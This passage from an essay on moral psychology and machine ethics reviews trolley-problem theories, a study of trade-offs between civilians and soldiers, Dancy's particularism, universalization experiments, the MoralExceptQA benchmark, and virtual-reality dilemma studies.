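The psychologist Joshua Greene explains the trolley verdicts differently. *On the Wrong Track* (Kahane, 2012) divides his explanation into the claims that automatic processes produce verdicts based on duties and prohibitions, and that controlled reasoning produces utilitarian ones. On this account, the thought of pushing a man triggers an automatic emotional reaction, while the thought of throwing a switch leaves people free to compare how many would die.

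Mikhail (2007) replies in *Moral Cognition and Computational Theory* that Greene's account cannot explain even simple counterexamples, and that any casebook of torts or criminal law contains plenty more. Ned and Oscar are one example. Hauser and colleagues point out that both throw a switch, so an alarm that responds to close physical harm should not distinguish them. Something must also set the alarm off. A surgeon and a mugger both put a blade into someone, so a witness who is alarmed only by the mugger must already have worked out what each is trying to do.

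Greene also doubts that anything like a dedicated moral faculty exists. In *The rise of moral cognition*, he compares morality to the category of vehicles, noting that a motorcycle has more in common mechanically with a lawn mower than with a sailboat. A programmer can mostly ignore this dispute. In slides for a talk, Mikhail (2017) lists several properties of moral judgement, including that it is computational, unconscious and innate, but a machine's moral judgement only needs to be computational.

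Whether moral rules are innate affects how a machine could acquire them. Mikhail argues that children encounter too little evidence to learn the moral rules they end up with, as Chomsky argued about grammar. If Mikhail is right, a machine that learns from examples would need either some built-in structure or far more examples than a child gets. But *The Neuroscience of Moral Judgment*, a review of the field, describes researchers as moving away from strong claims about innateness and towards an interest in moral learning.

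In one of these more recent explanations, Cushman (2013) proposes that people attach value both to types of action and to the outcomes they expect. Most people learn as children that shoving others is bad whatever the outcome, but hardly anyone learns this about throwing railway switches. A machine built on this account would need to store values for types of action and forecast outcomes, but it might not need to distinguish means from side effects. In its simplest form, though, the account gives no reason to judge Ned and Oscar differently.

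### Weighing lives in a war

Trolley cases force people to choose one extreme or the other, but other dilemmas often allow a compromise. Someone who has promised to help a friend paint a flat on the day their sister moves house can spend half the day helping each. Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, argue that the mind has a system for striking such balances. In their account, it unconsciously assigns weights to the conflicting values, works out which options are available, and picks the one that is most right given those weights.

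To test this, they wrote a dilemma with a middle course. Country A is certain to win a long war against country B but can choose how. If it fights only with conventional weapons, 6 million soldiers will die. If it bombs cities and kills 4 million civilians, B will surrender at once and almost no soldiers will die. It can also choose an outcome in between, saving about six soldiers for every four civilians killed. The civilians opposed the war, and the soldiers are conscripts. Participants chose the outcome they felt was morally right.

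In all, 1,745 American adults judged 21 versions with different numbers. Between 2 and 7 million soldiers were at risk, and each civilian death saved between 1.17 and 7 of them. Everyone then went through the 21 versions again with one fact changed: either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered. (Some people saw the changed set first.)

In at least one of their two sets, 71% of participants compromised, choosing to sacrifice some civilians but not all. Value-of-life models that add up one fixed number per victim can produce such compromises only as random error. If saving 1.5 soldiers is worth one civilian's life, it is worth the next civilian's life too, so such a model always recommends killing all the civilians or none. The compromises also conflict with a strict ban on harming people as a means, because the bombing works by killing civilians.

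The formula that Guzmán and colleagues fitted to the average answers allows for compromise. With their estimates rounded slightly, it comes to

v = √(αc) + √((1 − α)s)

where v is how right an outcome is, c is the number of civilians spared, s is the number of soldiers saved, and α is the weight on civilians. Because of the square roots, each further million lives saved on one side adds less than the million before, so the best option usually saves some of each. In the baseline α was 0.61, which means that the average participant gave civilians more weight than soldiers.

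### A consistency test borrowed from economics

To check whether compromises were just a sign of confusion, the researchers used the generalized axiom of revealed preference, a test that economists apply to shoppers. A sensible shopper buys different things as prices change, but all the purchases should be compatible with a single ranking of what the shopper wants. In the war dilemma, the "price" of saving soldiers is the number of civilians who must die for it.

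Two of the 21 versions show how someone can fail. In one, the options include killing 1 million civilians and losing 4 million soldiers, or killing 2 million civilians and losing no soldiers. Suppose Anna chooses the former. In the other version she could again have 1 million civilians and 4 million soldiers die, but she now prefers to kill 3 million civilians and lose no soldiers. That contradicts her earlier answer. She had judged 2 million dead civilians to be no better than the mixed outcome, and 3 million is clearly worse than 2 million. (The study counts lives saved instead of deaths, but Anna's answers clash that way too.)

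Longer chains of answers can also conflict, and a participant could commit up to 152 violations over the 21 versions. The figures below are for the baseline set. The researchers simulated the last three groups. For each simulated member of the "right trend" group, they drew the answer to each version at random from real participants' answers to that version. The group's answers therefore changed with the numbers as people's did on average, but no member's answers were based on an individual ranking.

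| Group | No violations | Seven or fewer | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Right trend, no ranking | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
| Perfectly consistent except for one slip | 39% | 76% | 1 |

People who always spare every civilian pass automatically, so the test is meaningful only for the 1,237 participants who compromised. About 1,000 of them, or 57% of all participants, gave at least one set of 21 answers that had no violations and did not repeat the same extreme choice every time.

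Passing the test means only that a person's answers are consistent with each other, so someone who chooses to bomb as many civilians as possible in all 21 versions would also pass.

### The dispute with Greene

Greene had suggested that the alarm against harming innocent people is an absolute demand, which the mind can't weigh against other values. If so, people should never feel that a compromise is right. When the war study appeared to refute this, he replied in a letter that his theory allows for people to compromise. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that he missed the main point, that the compromises were consistent. He had cited a version of his theory in which the mind combines emotion with a count of lives. They object that this version is too vague to predict how many civilians people would sacrifice, and includes nothing that would keep the answers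 consistent.

That seems a fair criticism of the theory as it stands. The researchers' claim that conscious reasoning could not have produced consistent compromises is weaker. They argue that a person would have to keep track of up to 435 comparisons, but a simple rule such as "always go for the middle" makes this unnecessary. Apart from effects of rounding, someone who spares half the civilians and saves half the soldiers in every version makes the same choices as someone who maximises c × s, and so passes the test. This rule can't explain the average answers, since people saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, but it might explain why some individuals passed.

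### Why consistent answers can still depend on context

The researchers tested consistency separately within each set of 21 answers, where only the numbers varied. When they changed who had consented to the war, α fell from 0.61 to 0.49 if the civilians had supported it and rose to 0.80 if the soldiers had volunteered. With 4 million civilians and 6 million soldiers, the fitted formula gives about 2.0 million civilians spared in the baseline, 1.6 million if they supported the war, and 2.9 million if the soldiers are volunteers. A machine with the baseline weights would be perfectly consistent but would still get the other two cases wrong. The researchers call these variants "frames", but they differ in their facts and not just their wording, so they show the same kind of context-dependence as the injured cyclist example.

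The shifts were orderly. In both variants, 69% of participants never chose more deaths for a group when it was unwilling than when it was willing, compared with less than 1% of simulated participants who only followed the average trend. So a general rule may well underlie the weights, for example that people who consent to a risk have a weaker claim to protection from it. But the study varied only one morally relevant fact, and a rule about which way that fact should shift the weights doesn't determine how far they should move.

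Under this account, a machine can easily pick the best option, because computers are good at maximising a formula. Listing the options is harder. *The Influence of Spatial Distance and Trade-Off Salience on Ethical Decision-Making*, an eye-tracking study, points out that real situations do not come with an exact exchange rate between soldiers and civilians. Setting the weights is harder still, and the account helps least here, because Guzmán and colleagues leave open how the mind combines conflicting values into a formula. If the soldiers had volunteered because their government lied to them about the war, most people would probably have a view on how much that matters, but a machine could not work out from the fitted formula what α should be.

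## The objection that moral judgement cannot be written as rules

Generalists expect a further principle to determine how much a government's lie to its volunteers should change the weight given to civilian lives. Particularists think there may be no such principle, and that a person can judge the case well without one.

The British philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended this view since 1983. In *Moral Particularism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he compares principles to crutches that a morally sensitive person could do without. He accepts that some moral principles may exist but denies that moral thought depends on them. Chappell points out in a 2005 review of Dancy's book *Ethics without Principles* that particularism has to claim more than that details matter or that nobody should decide moral questions "algorithmically", because most generalists would agree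 with both.

### How a reason can change sides

Dancy distinguishes two kinds of principle. An absolute principle makes every act of a certain type wrong, whatever else is true of it. Two such principles can't both be true if they give opposite verdicts on the same act, so a morality built from them can't allow for real conflicts between reasons. But such conflicts are common. For example, a man who promised to keep his sister's illness secret may learn that her doctor is about to prescribe a drug that would harm her. A contributory principle allows for this conflict, because under it breaking a promise always counts against an act, but other considerations can outweigh it. The British philosopher W. D. Ross built a moral theory out of contributory principles in 1930.

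A programmer could represent each of Ross's principles by a weight whose sign never changes, though Ross did not supply the weights. Dancy rejects these principles too. He holds that a reason for an act in one case may be no reason in another, or even a reason against it, and calls this the "holism of reasons". Most of the examples below come from his books *Moral Reasons* and *Ethics Without Principles*. The Harvard philosopher Selim Berker collected them in a seminar handout, *Applications in the Theory of Practical Reasons* (2013). The last example is from Dancy's encyclopedia entry.

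| Fact about the act | Usual effect | Exception |
|---|---|---|
| It would give the agent pleasure | Counts for it | Little Joe squashes worms for fun |
| It would cause someone pain | Counts against it | Every right act pains Satan |
| It would return a book to the person who lent it | Counts for it | The lender stole the book from a library |
| The agent promised to do it | Counts for it | The agent made the promise under duress |
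| It is illegal | Counts against it | The act is a protest against a law that intrudes on private life |

Holism differs from the idea that one reason can outweigh another. Someone who gives pleasure a fixed positive weight can still condemn Joe, because the cruelty might outweigh his fun, but they must accept that his enjoyment makes the act slightly better than it would be without it. Suppose another boy squashes the same worms on a dare and hates it. Dancy would say that Joe's act is worse *because* he enjoys it, and no positive weight for pleasure can give that result.

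Not everyone shares this intuition. Berker notes that a utilitarian who cares only about pleasure and pain can explain it away by judging acts separately from agents. On this view, Joe's enjoyment shows that something is wrong with Joe, but it does not make the act any worse. This reply is reasonable for the worms but much less convincing for the stolen book.

Since about 2000, Dancy has relied less on examples and more on an analogy with reasons for belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks it would be very strange if moral reasons had a different logic from all other reasons. Berker doubts that the drug case is representative, and many philosophers who study knowledge would deny that the red appearance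 was ever the whole reason. The whole reason might be that the thing looks red *to someone whose eyes are working normally*, which is always a reason to believe it is red.

### From shifting reasons to the absence of principles

Even if holism is true, it does not follow that no principles suffice. Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge, the best-known critics of that inference, reply that reasons may shift from case to case in a way that a principle can describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) reports their example of a theory on which the good is pleasure that is not malicious. On that theory pleasure is a reason only when it is not malicious, but the theory is still a short principle.

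Joe's case needs a principle that turns the reason round, which is no harder to write. Let x be 1 if an act gives the agent pleasure and 0 if it does not, and let m be 1 if the pleasure is malicious and 0 if it is not. Then let pleasure contribute

x(1 − 2m)

to the case for the act. Ordinary pleasure contributes 1, malicious pleasure contributes −1, and an act that gives no pleasure contributes nothing. This is a feature interaction, much like the one that Agrawal and colleagues found between crossing illegally and being human. So Dancy's examples are good evidence against a sum of fixed weights, but they do not show that moral judgement is beyond rules.

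One of Dancy's answers is that a principle which includes all the exceptions no longer states a reason. Suppose a promise is a reason to act only if nobody forced the person to make it. Dancy calls the absence of force an "enabling condition", which must hold for the promise to count but is not itself a reason to do anything. A principle that lists the promise together with every enabling condition guarantees that the list contains a reason, but Dancy doubts that a reason needs such a guarantee. This may be right about reasons, but the guarantee would still be useful to a programmer.

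Dancy's worry that the list of exceptions might never end matters more for machines. A promise doesn't bind if it was made under duress or if the promised act is immoral, and there may always be another exception that nobody has thought of. Berker replies that it is hard to think of more than three or four such conditions for any of Dancy's cases.

If 20 yes-or-no features can interact in any way, a programmer may need over a million entries to cover every combination, but if the contribution of each feature depends on at most four others, each feature needs only 2^4 = 16 numbers, and all 20 need 320. Someone would still have to find out which four conditions matter for each feature, but 320 numbers is a manageable amount to learn from examples. *Turning on Default Reasons* similarly argues that codifying morality would look much more plausible if the number of possible reasons were finite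 and manageable. Particularists resist this by allowing almost anything to be a reason in the right context, even the colour of someone's shoelaces.

The figure of 320 also depends on the assumption that the contributions add up once the conditions have been applied, which Dancy denies as well. In Berker's reconstruction, moral facts have three levels: the plain facts about an act, the reasons they provide, and the overall verdict. Dancy thinks that neither the step from facts to reasons nor the step from reasons to verdict can be codified. Holism concerns only the first step. Berker argued in 2007 that denying codification at both steps goes too far, because if no finite rule connects the reasons in a case with the verdict, it becomes unclear what it means for a fact to "count in favour" of an act.

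Dancy also argues that even if true moral principles existed, holism would make them "cosmic accidents", so it would be odd for moral philosophers to spend their time looking for them. McKeever and Ridge reply that this depends on what goodness is. If goodness is identical to non-malicious pleasure, a principle that equates the two is not an accident. A programmer could also use a principle that was only accidentally true, as long as it stayed true.

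### Turning the argument against machines

Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser used uncodifiability against machine ethics in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, published in 2015. Their subject was autonomous weapons, but the argument would apply to any machine that has to make moral judgements:

1. No list of rules captures human moral judgement.
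2. Moral judgement therefore requires some further ability. This might be the ability to see certain facts as moral considerations, to imagine morally, to have moral experiences, or to adjust one's principles and one's verdicts on cases until they fit together.
3. Robots cannot in principle have any of these abilities.
4. So robots cannot replicate human moral judgement.

They set a demanding standard for codifying morality: someone with no moral education must be able to apply the rules competently in any situation. The formula for Joe's pleasure fails this test because it relies on the word "malicious". A person who knew nothing about morality could not always tell malicious pleasure from harmless pleasure, and neither could a machine that had only the formula. McKeever and Ridge's reply therefore doesn't fully answer the first step, since rules may exist and still be useless to anyone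 who can't already recognise what they mention.

The objection depends mostly on its third step, which particularism does not support. Dancy argues that good judges do not need principles, but he gives no reason to think they must be human. If a good judge is someone who notices what matters in each case, whether a machine can do so is a separate question.

Particularists often describe moral knowledge as a kind of perception. The philosopher John McDowell wrote in 1979 that people know what to do by seeing situations in a distinctive way, not by applying universal principles. McKeever and Ridge point out that people can also see that a sentence is ungrammatical, even though grammar has rules. The people who couldn't explain their verdicts on Denise and Frank may likewise have been following rules they couldn't state. That someone can't state a rule is therefore weak evidence that their judgement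 doesn't follow one.

Purves and colleagues have a second argument, which does not depend on whether moral judgement can be written as rules. They say that even if a robot made the same decisions as a good person, it would not make them for the right reasons. By this standard, a robot would need moral competence, or something stronger.

### Learning from cases without principles

If the difficulty lies in writing the rules down, a machine might avoid it by learning from examples. The philosopher Marcello Guarini tried this in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). He trained a small neural network on short descriptions of one person killing another or letting them die, with details such as the motive. Each case was labelled acceptable or unacceptable, but the network was given no moral principles. Guarini concluded that a system could do some non-trivial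 sorting of moral cases without consulting principles.

Particularists have no reason to be embarrassed by this. Dancy had suggested that neural networks might help explain how people learn morality without principles. He compares knowing what cruelty is to knowing the word "and". An English speaker can use the word to join two statements, to say that two and two make four, and to begin a scolding ("And what do you think you are doing?"). Dancy thinks no core meaning connects these uses. Speakers know a range of things the word can do, which helps them understand new uses. Developers of language models hope their systems learn something similar. Stenseke (2025), in *How to build nice robots*, a doctoral thesis from Lund University, also argues for building moral machines "bottom-up", with close attention to the human practices in which they will operate.

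A generalist could object that a trained network is itself a rule, because it is a fixed function that always gives the same output for the same input. But nearly everyone in this debate already accepts that some such function exists. Two acts can't differ morally unless they also differ in some other way, so in theory one could list every possible combination of facts with its verdict. Both sides agree that this list would not be a moral principle, because it would be impossibly long, most of the facts in it would be irrelevant, and it would not explain why anything was wrong. The particularist can say the same about the network's weights. I think this reply succeeds, but it also means that a machine can do without moral principles, so their absence is no longer an objection to building the machine.

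Guarini's experiment shows less about machines that have to deal with the world, because he had already decided which facts about each killing to include in the description. A network that receives "motive: self-defence" as an input does not have to identify the morally relevant facts itself, which is one of the hardest parts of moral judgement and the first ability on Kilov and colleagues' list.

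Guarini thought that people still need principles to change their minds about moral questions. Suppose a nurse thinks it acceptable to switch off a dying patient's ventilator but wrong to give the patient a lethal injection. She then decides that the difference between the two cases doesn't matter and revises one of her verdicts. Guarini argued that principles explain such revisions best. A simple classifier can't revise its verdicts this way, because its outputs stay the same until someone retrains it.

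Dancy would instead say that the first case shows the nurse how a feature *might* matter in the second, but not that it must. He suggests that generalists may require people to judge two similar cases alike unless they can state a principle that separates them, whereas a particularist might ask only for a reason. An inspector who found that a hospital's software treated two similar patients differently could apply either standard. The particularist's standard is easier to meet and to abuse, since one can nearly always find some difference between two patients.

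McKeever and Ridge also use learning to argue for generalism. People with good judgement cope with new cases, which they say would be a mystery unless the number of possible reasons were finite and the conditions that affect them worked in regular ways. Critics reply that people gain knowledge in other areas without principles, or that moral skill is less reliable than McKeever and Ridge suppose and can fail in completely unfamiliar circumstances. Researchers can test part of this by checking whether the exceptions people make follow a pattern.

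### What if everyone felt free to do that?

Some of the best evidence of such a pattern comes from cases that no existing rule covers. In *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*, Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) told participants about 20 people on holiday who fish in the same lake. A new hook would let each of them catch many more fish. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but if more than seven do, the fish will die out by the end of the summer. John wants to use the hook, and he knows nobody else will. Participants judged whether it was acceptable for him to do so.

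Judged only by its consequences, John's use of the hook is acceptable, since one hook does no damage. Many people still feel that he shouldn't use it, and if asked why, they would probably say "What if everybody did that?" Taken literally, this question would also make it wrong to become a dentist, because a society of only dentists would collapse. Levine and colleagues therefore propose that people imagine everyone *feeling free* to do it. Everyone already feels free to become a dentist, and this causes no trouble because few people want to.

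Their model compares a world in which nobody does the act with one in which everybody does it who would like to:

P(acceptable) = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(nᵢ)) + β))

Here U(n) measures how well things go for everyone if n people act, and nᵢ is the number who would act if they felt free to. The number τ sets how strongly the comparison affects the verdict, and β sets how readily people approve when the two worlds are equally good. Negative values of β make approval more likely.

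The main experiment varied only how many others were interested. In one version, none of the other 19 people wanted more fish. In the other, all 19 wanted to use the hook but had decided not to because they worried about the fish. In both versions, John knew he would be the only one to use the hook. Of the 608 people in the analysis, 76% of those who read the first version found his act acceptable, compared with 44% of those who read the second.

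To apply the formula to this case, let U be 0 if the fish survive and −1 if they die out. When nobody else is interested, U(0) − U(nᵢ) is 0, so only β affects the result, and β = −1.15 gives 1/(1 + e^(−1.15)), or 76% approval. When 19 others are interested, the difference is 1, and with the same β, τ = 1.39 gives 1/(1 + e^(0.24)), or 44%. Matching these two percentages is not evidence for the formula, because two adjustable numbers can reproduce any two percentages. But with the same values, the formula also predicts approval for other lakes. If eight people are interested, it should be 44% in a lake where seven hooks kill off the fish, and 76% in one that can support ten.

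### Testing the model against simpler explanations

Participants might also have disapproved because the others' restraint suggested a norm against the hook. A second experiment tested this with 250 people. Everyone else at the lake refused to use the hook because they were committed to traditional fishing, and they did not know that it could endanger the fish. In one version, the hook would wipe out the fish if more than five people used it, and 51% of participants approved of John using it. In the other, any number of people could use it safely, and 93% approved. The others behaved the same way in both versions, so a norm inferred from their behaviour can't explain the difference.

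A further experiment tested whose welfare people consider. John now ran a tour boat and wanted to use a new motor oil that would kill the fish if too many people used it. He would lose nothing if the fish died. Only 42% approved of him using it when the fishermen were interested in using the oil, compared with 71% when they were not. People seem to imagine the effect on everyone, not just on the person whose act they are judging.

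Each of 350 participants then judged John's act six times, as the number of other interested people varied from 0 to 19. For half of the participants, the fish died out once seven people used the hook, and for the other half, once 13 did.

- 55% approved of John's act every time.
- 18% disapproved every time.
- 27% changed their verdict with the number of interested people.

In the last group, approval fell mainly around the point where the fish would be in danger, and that point differed between the two lakes. The researchers fitted the formula to this group alone, about 95 people. These people were selected because their verdicts depended on a number, so it would be circular to treat the fit as evidence of that dependence. But the selection did not determine where approval would fall, and a single pair of values for τ and β fitted both lakes well.

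The model fit better still when the researchers replaced their idealised U with other participants' estimates of how well things would go. The Akaike Information Criterion, which is similar to BIC but penalises each parameter by only 2 points, fell from 621 to 609. Both versions have the same two parameters, so the drop means that the verdicts are about e^6, or 400, times more probable under the version with people's estimates. This comparison is between two forms of the same model. A separate test on the whole sample counts against the explanation from norms, because allowing for the danger point predicted verdicts better than the number of interested people alone (p = 0.013).

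So universalization predicts a minority's verdicts on lakes like this one quite well, but doesn't predict the majority's. The first experiment suggests a similar share, since the gap between 76% and 44% means that about a third of people changed their verdict depending on how many others were interested. These shares exclude the 394 of 1,000 recruits who failed the control questions in that experiment, and the half of the 700 recruits who failed them in the experiment with two lakes. Some exclusions are necessary, because someone who believes that others will copy John may object to the real consequences. But the results describe only people who accepted the premises of an unusual story.

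Children show a weaker version of the pattern. The researchers told children aged 4 to 11 about a path made of rocks and a boy who wanted to take one for his collection. Most gave the same answer whether or not other children wanted rocks too. About 14% approved only when nobody else was interested, and 6% approved only when others were. The difference is small, but it suggests that this way of judging does not require training in philosophy, contrary to what the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg thought.

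### Jumping the queue

Particularists are usually more interested in exceptions to accepted rules than in new cases that no rule covers yet. In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, first released in 2022, Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues studied exceptions to the rule against jumping the queue. They asked people whether it was acceptable to do so in a range of everyday situations, and used the answers to build a model of people's preferences that a machine could work with. The verdicts depended on the situation, but the researchers could describe much of that dependence with a limited set of considerations.

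Suppose a customer in a busy café drops her spoon and goes to the front of the queue to ask for another. Universalization can explain why few people would mind. The queue would hardly slow down if everyone who dropped a spoon felt free to do this, but it would stop working if everyone in a hurry felt free to order first. Simply adding up the consequences would also permit her request, since it would delay the others by only a few seconds. So would an agreement among the customers, who would presumably all want the same freedom when they drop their own spoons. People's judgements about an ordinary queue therefore can't always show which of these methods they use.

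The accounts lead to different verdicts when breaking a rule would do more good than harm but the person who bears the harm would never agree to it. Suppose a man could earn £500 by taking his neighbour's van for the day without asking, and the neighbour would lose £100 of work, leaving a net gain of £400. If the man kept all the money, the neighbour would surely refuse, but he might well accept if he received £300 of it. In *When Rules Are Over-Ruled* (2024), Levine and colleagues propose that people sometimes carry out a "virtual bargain", in which they imagine what the parties would agree to if they could negotiate, and permit the exception if the parties would agree to it. They report experimental verdicts that neither fixed rules nor a comparison of outcomes could explain.

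People may also be using virtual bargaining when they universalize. Levine and colleagues say they can't tell from their lake data whether participants added up everyone's welfare or imagined a rule that everyone would accept. The difference matters for a machine because adding up welfare requires one total, while bargaining requires an estimate of what each person wants and would settle for.

### An early test of language models

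The research on exceptions soon led to a test for machines called MoralExceptQA, which Zhijing Jin, Levine and colleagues introduced in *When to Make Exceptions* (2022). It contains 148 short cases with human verdicts. Each case involves breaking one of three rules: don't jump the queue, don't interfere with other people's property, and don't cannonball into the pool. A system has to predict whether people would find the exception acceptable.

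The researchers also tried to improve a language model's answers by having it answer a series of questions before giving its verdict, such as what the rule was for and who would be better or worse off. With these questions the model reached an F1 score of about 64%, compared with about 58% for the best of seven existing systems. (F1 is a measure of accuracy that also penalises a system for neglecting one of the possible answers.) The improvement fits the idea that exceptions depend on a few recurring considerations. But 148 cases is a small sample, and the researchers, not the model, chose the questions. The systems are also long obsolete, so their scores can't be used to judge current language models.

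### What remains if exceptions can be computed

A machine using the universalization formula must first define the action that everyone would feel free to take. Levine and colleagues raise this problem themselves. If John uses the hook on 17 July, the rule might be that everybody may use it, that everybody named John may use it, or that everybody may use it on 17 July. The first rule fails under the formula when enough people are interested, but the second would probably pass, since few lakes have eight people named John. People dismiss the second rule at once because a name is obviously irrelevant, but a machine would need some way to determine that.

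Names are an easy case. Suppose a driver parks in a bus lane to help an elderly passenger into a clinic. The relevant description could be parking in a bus lane, parking there to help someone who can't walk far, or parking there for two minutes when no bus is due. Each gives a different nᵢ and so perhaps a different verdict. Choosing between them requires a sense of which features matter, and particularists say principles can't replace that ability. A generalist can add a rule for choosing descriptions, but the particularist will ask how the machine knows when that rule applies.

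The same difficulty affects the choice of method. Universalization is the wrong way to explain why it is bad to punch someone, since a single punch already hurts. People seem to know when to count consequences, when to follow a rule and when to ask what would happen if everybody felt free to act, though Levine and colleagues leave open how people know this. The choice need not lead to an endless regress of rules, since people stop somewhere, and a machine might learn from examples where to stop, as Guarini's network learned to sort killings. If so, the particularist's objection becomes a question that philosophical argument can't answer, namely how many examples a machine needs and how badly it fails when a case is unlike any of them.

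Even a perfect model of the exceptions people make would not refute particularism as a normative view. If most people excused queue-jumpers who wore expensive clothes, a model could learn that pattern, but the clothes would still be no reason to let anyone go first.

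## How far context changes people's moral judgements

The number of examples a machine needs depends on how often people's verdicts change with the circumstances, and on whether those changes follow a pattern. Psychologists test this by changing something about a dilemma, such as the medium in which people encounter it or the answers they may give. Some changes make hardly any difference, while others reverse the majority verdict. Occasionally the same change has little effect on one dilemma but reverses the majority verdict on another.

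### Pushing a man in text and in virtual reality

In *Virtual Morality* (2016), Francis, Howard and colleagues presented the footbridge case in two forms at Plymouth University in England. Twenty students read it along with nine other dilemmas. They had ten seconds to say whether pushing the man was morally acceptable, and another ten to say whether they would do it. Twenty other students put on a headset and stood on a virtual footbridge with a large man in front of them. A voice told them that a train was coming, and later that they could push the man onto the tracks to save the people there, but that it was their choice. They then had ten seconds to push him with a joystick or do nothing. The people on the tracks shouted for help. A second study repeated this with 60 members of the public.

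| | Students | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Readers who found pushing acceptable | 20% | 10% |
| Readers who said they would push | 10% | 10% |
| Headset wearers who pushed | 70% | 63% |

The groups were small (70% means 14 people out of 20), but differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance. The joystick doesn't seem to explain them either. When 40 more students answered written dilemmas, those who used a joystick gave much the same answers as those who used a keyboard. In the second study, the headset group happened to score higher on a psychopathy questionnaire, which might have contributed to the difference, but the scores did not predict who pushed.

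However, the groups also did different tasks. The readers judged whether pushing was right and predicted what they would do, whereas the headset wearers acted and were not asked whether pushing was right. The 70% is therefore a rate of moral choice, and the 20% a rate of moral judgement. Some of the people who pushed may have thought it wrong, and some may have pushed because they knew that nobody would die. Anyone inferring judgements from these choices would conclude that most people approve of pushing, when most people who read the case say they don't. Drivers' choices and observers' verdicts agreed much better in the Osnabrück traffic scenes.

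Pucci and Gagliardi (2025), in *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality*, review 26 experiments of this kind. In all five research projects on the footbridge dilemma for which they give percentages for both formats, more people pushed in virtual reality than endorsed pushing in text, by 12 to more than 60 percentage points. The largest gap was among people who had drunk alcohol, but those given a placebo still showed a gap of 50 points. The gap was smaller for the switch case. Patil and colleagues found that people sacrificed one person to save several in 95% of virtual dilemmas and 76% of written ones, and another experiment found 82% and 77%.

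Patil and colleagues gave the same people moral dilemmas both as text and in virtual reality. People who read the dilemmas first often changed their answers in the headset, while those who began with the headset tended to make the same choices when they read the text. So a person's answer to a written dilemma can depend on what they did a few minutes earlier.

Francis and colleagues explain their result with Cushman's theory of how people value actions and outcomes. Seeing the five people on the track might make their deaths weigh more heavily than a learned aversion to shoving someone. Later experiments in the review count against this. In one, participants could not see the victims, but 54% still pushed. Two other studies made the deaths of the five less noticeable and then more noticeable, and neither change had a clear effect on how many people pushed. Replacing the push with a gesture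 made no difference either. The effect seems robust, but without knowing its cause, one can't predict which other dilemmas would produce it.

### Why choices in traffic changed so little

Sütfeld and colleagues made a similar comparison for traffic in 2019, with a different result. In their first experiment, 85 people chose which of two obstacles to spare, in 20 animated trials and 20 that used only text and simple symbols. Half wore a headset and had about four seconds to choose, while the others used an ordinary screen with no time limit. In a second experiment, 93 people wore headsets and had either about four seconds or less than two. In every condition, participants spared children about 90% of the time and elderly people about 10%.

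There were two exceptions. In the second experiment, elderly people fared better in animations than in text, but some participants said they found it hard to tell the animated elderly figures from younger adults, so they may have misjudged the figures' ages. Preferences also weakened when people had less than two seconds to choose, as one would expect if they made more mistakes. Several other comparisons were inconclusive, so they don't show that the medium has no effect. But the headset's effect on the preference for children was likely between −2.3 and 4.4, compared with 9.5 for the preference itself, so even the low end of that range would leave a strong preference for children.

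Both findings can be true, and one reason is that Sütfeld and colleagues asked people which obstacle to spare in every condition. They compared choices across conditions, while Francis and colleagues compared choices with verdicts. Another reason, according to Sütfeld and colleagues, is that philosophers usually design classic dilemmas to make moral principles conflict, whereas traffic dilemmas mostly ask people to compare potential victims.

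A choice model shows why this matters. In the obstacle model, the choice depends on the difference between two values. If a headset adds the same amount to the value of everyone in view, the two additions cancel out. If it doubles every value, people choose more consistently but still favour the same victims. The score for pushing the man off the footbridge also includes P, the penalty for pushing someone:

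X = w(five people) − w(one man) − P

Approval of 10% corresponds to a score of about −2.2, and a pushing rate of 63% to about 0.5. Something about the virtual version therefore raised the score by about 2.7, perhaps by lowering P. A change in P would not affect choices in traffic cases, because neither option involves pushing anyone. A model of those choices could work equally well in text and in virtual reality without its designers learning anything about P.

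Even in traffic dilemmas, the medium can produce choices that nobody would defend. Pucci and Gagliardi describe a simulator experiment in which 32 drivers had two seconds to react in poor visibility. Only 43% chose to hit one pedestrian instead of five, and only 62.5% avoided the five when the other lane was empty. Hardly anyone can have thought it better to hit five people than nobody, so the drivers most likely lacked the time to see what was in front of them or to steer away. A machine fitted to their choices would learn these mistakes as if they were moral preferences.

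### The position of the person judging

Drivers, passengers and pedestrians may see the same collision differently. Kallioinen, Pershina and colleagues (2019), in *Moral Judgements on the Actions of Self-Driving Cars and Human Drivers*, showed 184 people pairs of virtual scenes in which a car could endanger either of two groups. Participants watched from inside the car, as a roadside observer, or as one of the pedestrians at risk. They judged which action was more acceptable but did not control the car.

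The results of this experiment and a second one with simpler animations were mixed. People who watched from a pedestrian's position preferred the car to endanger its occupants rather than themselves. But they showed no preference for saving themselves when the alternative was to endanger other pedestrians. Self-interest alone would produce both preferences, so perhaps they also felt that people who travel by car should bear the risk. Participants' positions influenced their judgements of human drivers more than their judgements of self-driving cars. Participants also had a somewhat stronger preference for minimising harm when the car was self-driving than when a human was driving.

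A model fitted only to drivers' choices can't detect differences of this kind or the effect of personal relationships. Researchers have rarely tested that effect in simulators. Pucci and Gagliardi report one attempt, in which 40 people decided whether to risk their own lives or kill pedestrians. Their choices didn't differ significantly when the pedestrian was someone they loved. The reviewers call this surprising, but 40 people are too few to conclude that parents would treat their own child like a stranger's.

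### Adding a third answer

The simulators and the Moral Machine survey all made people choose a victim. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, argue that forcing that choice conceals a preference for treating people equally. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain how self-driving cars should decide. About half had only two options, such as killing men to save women or the reverse. The rest could also choose to have the car treat both groups equally.

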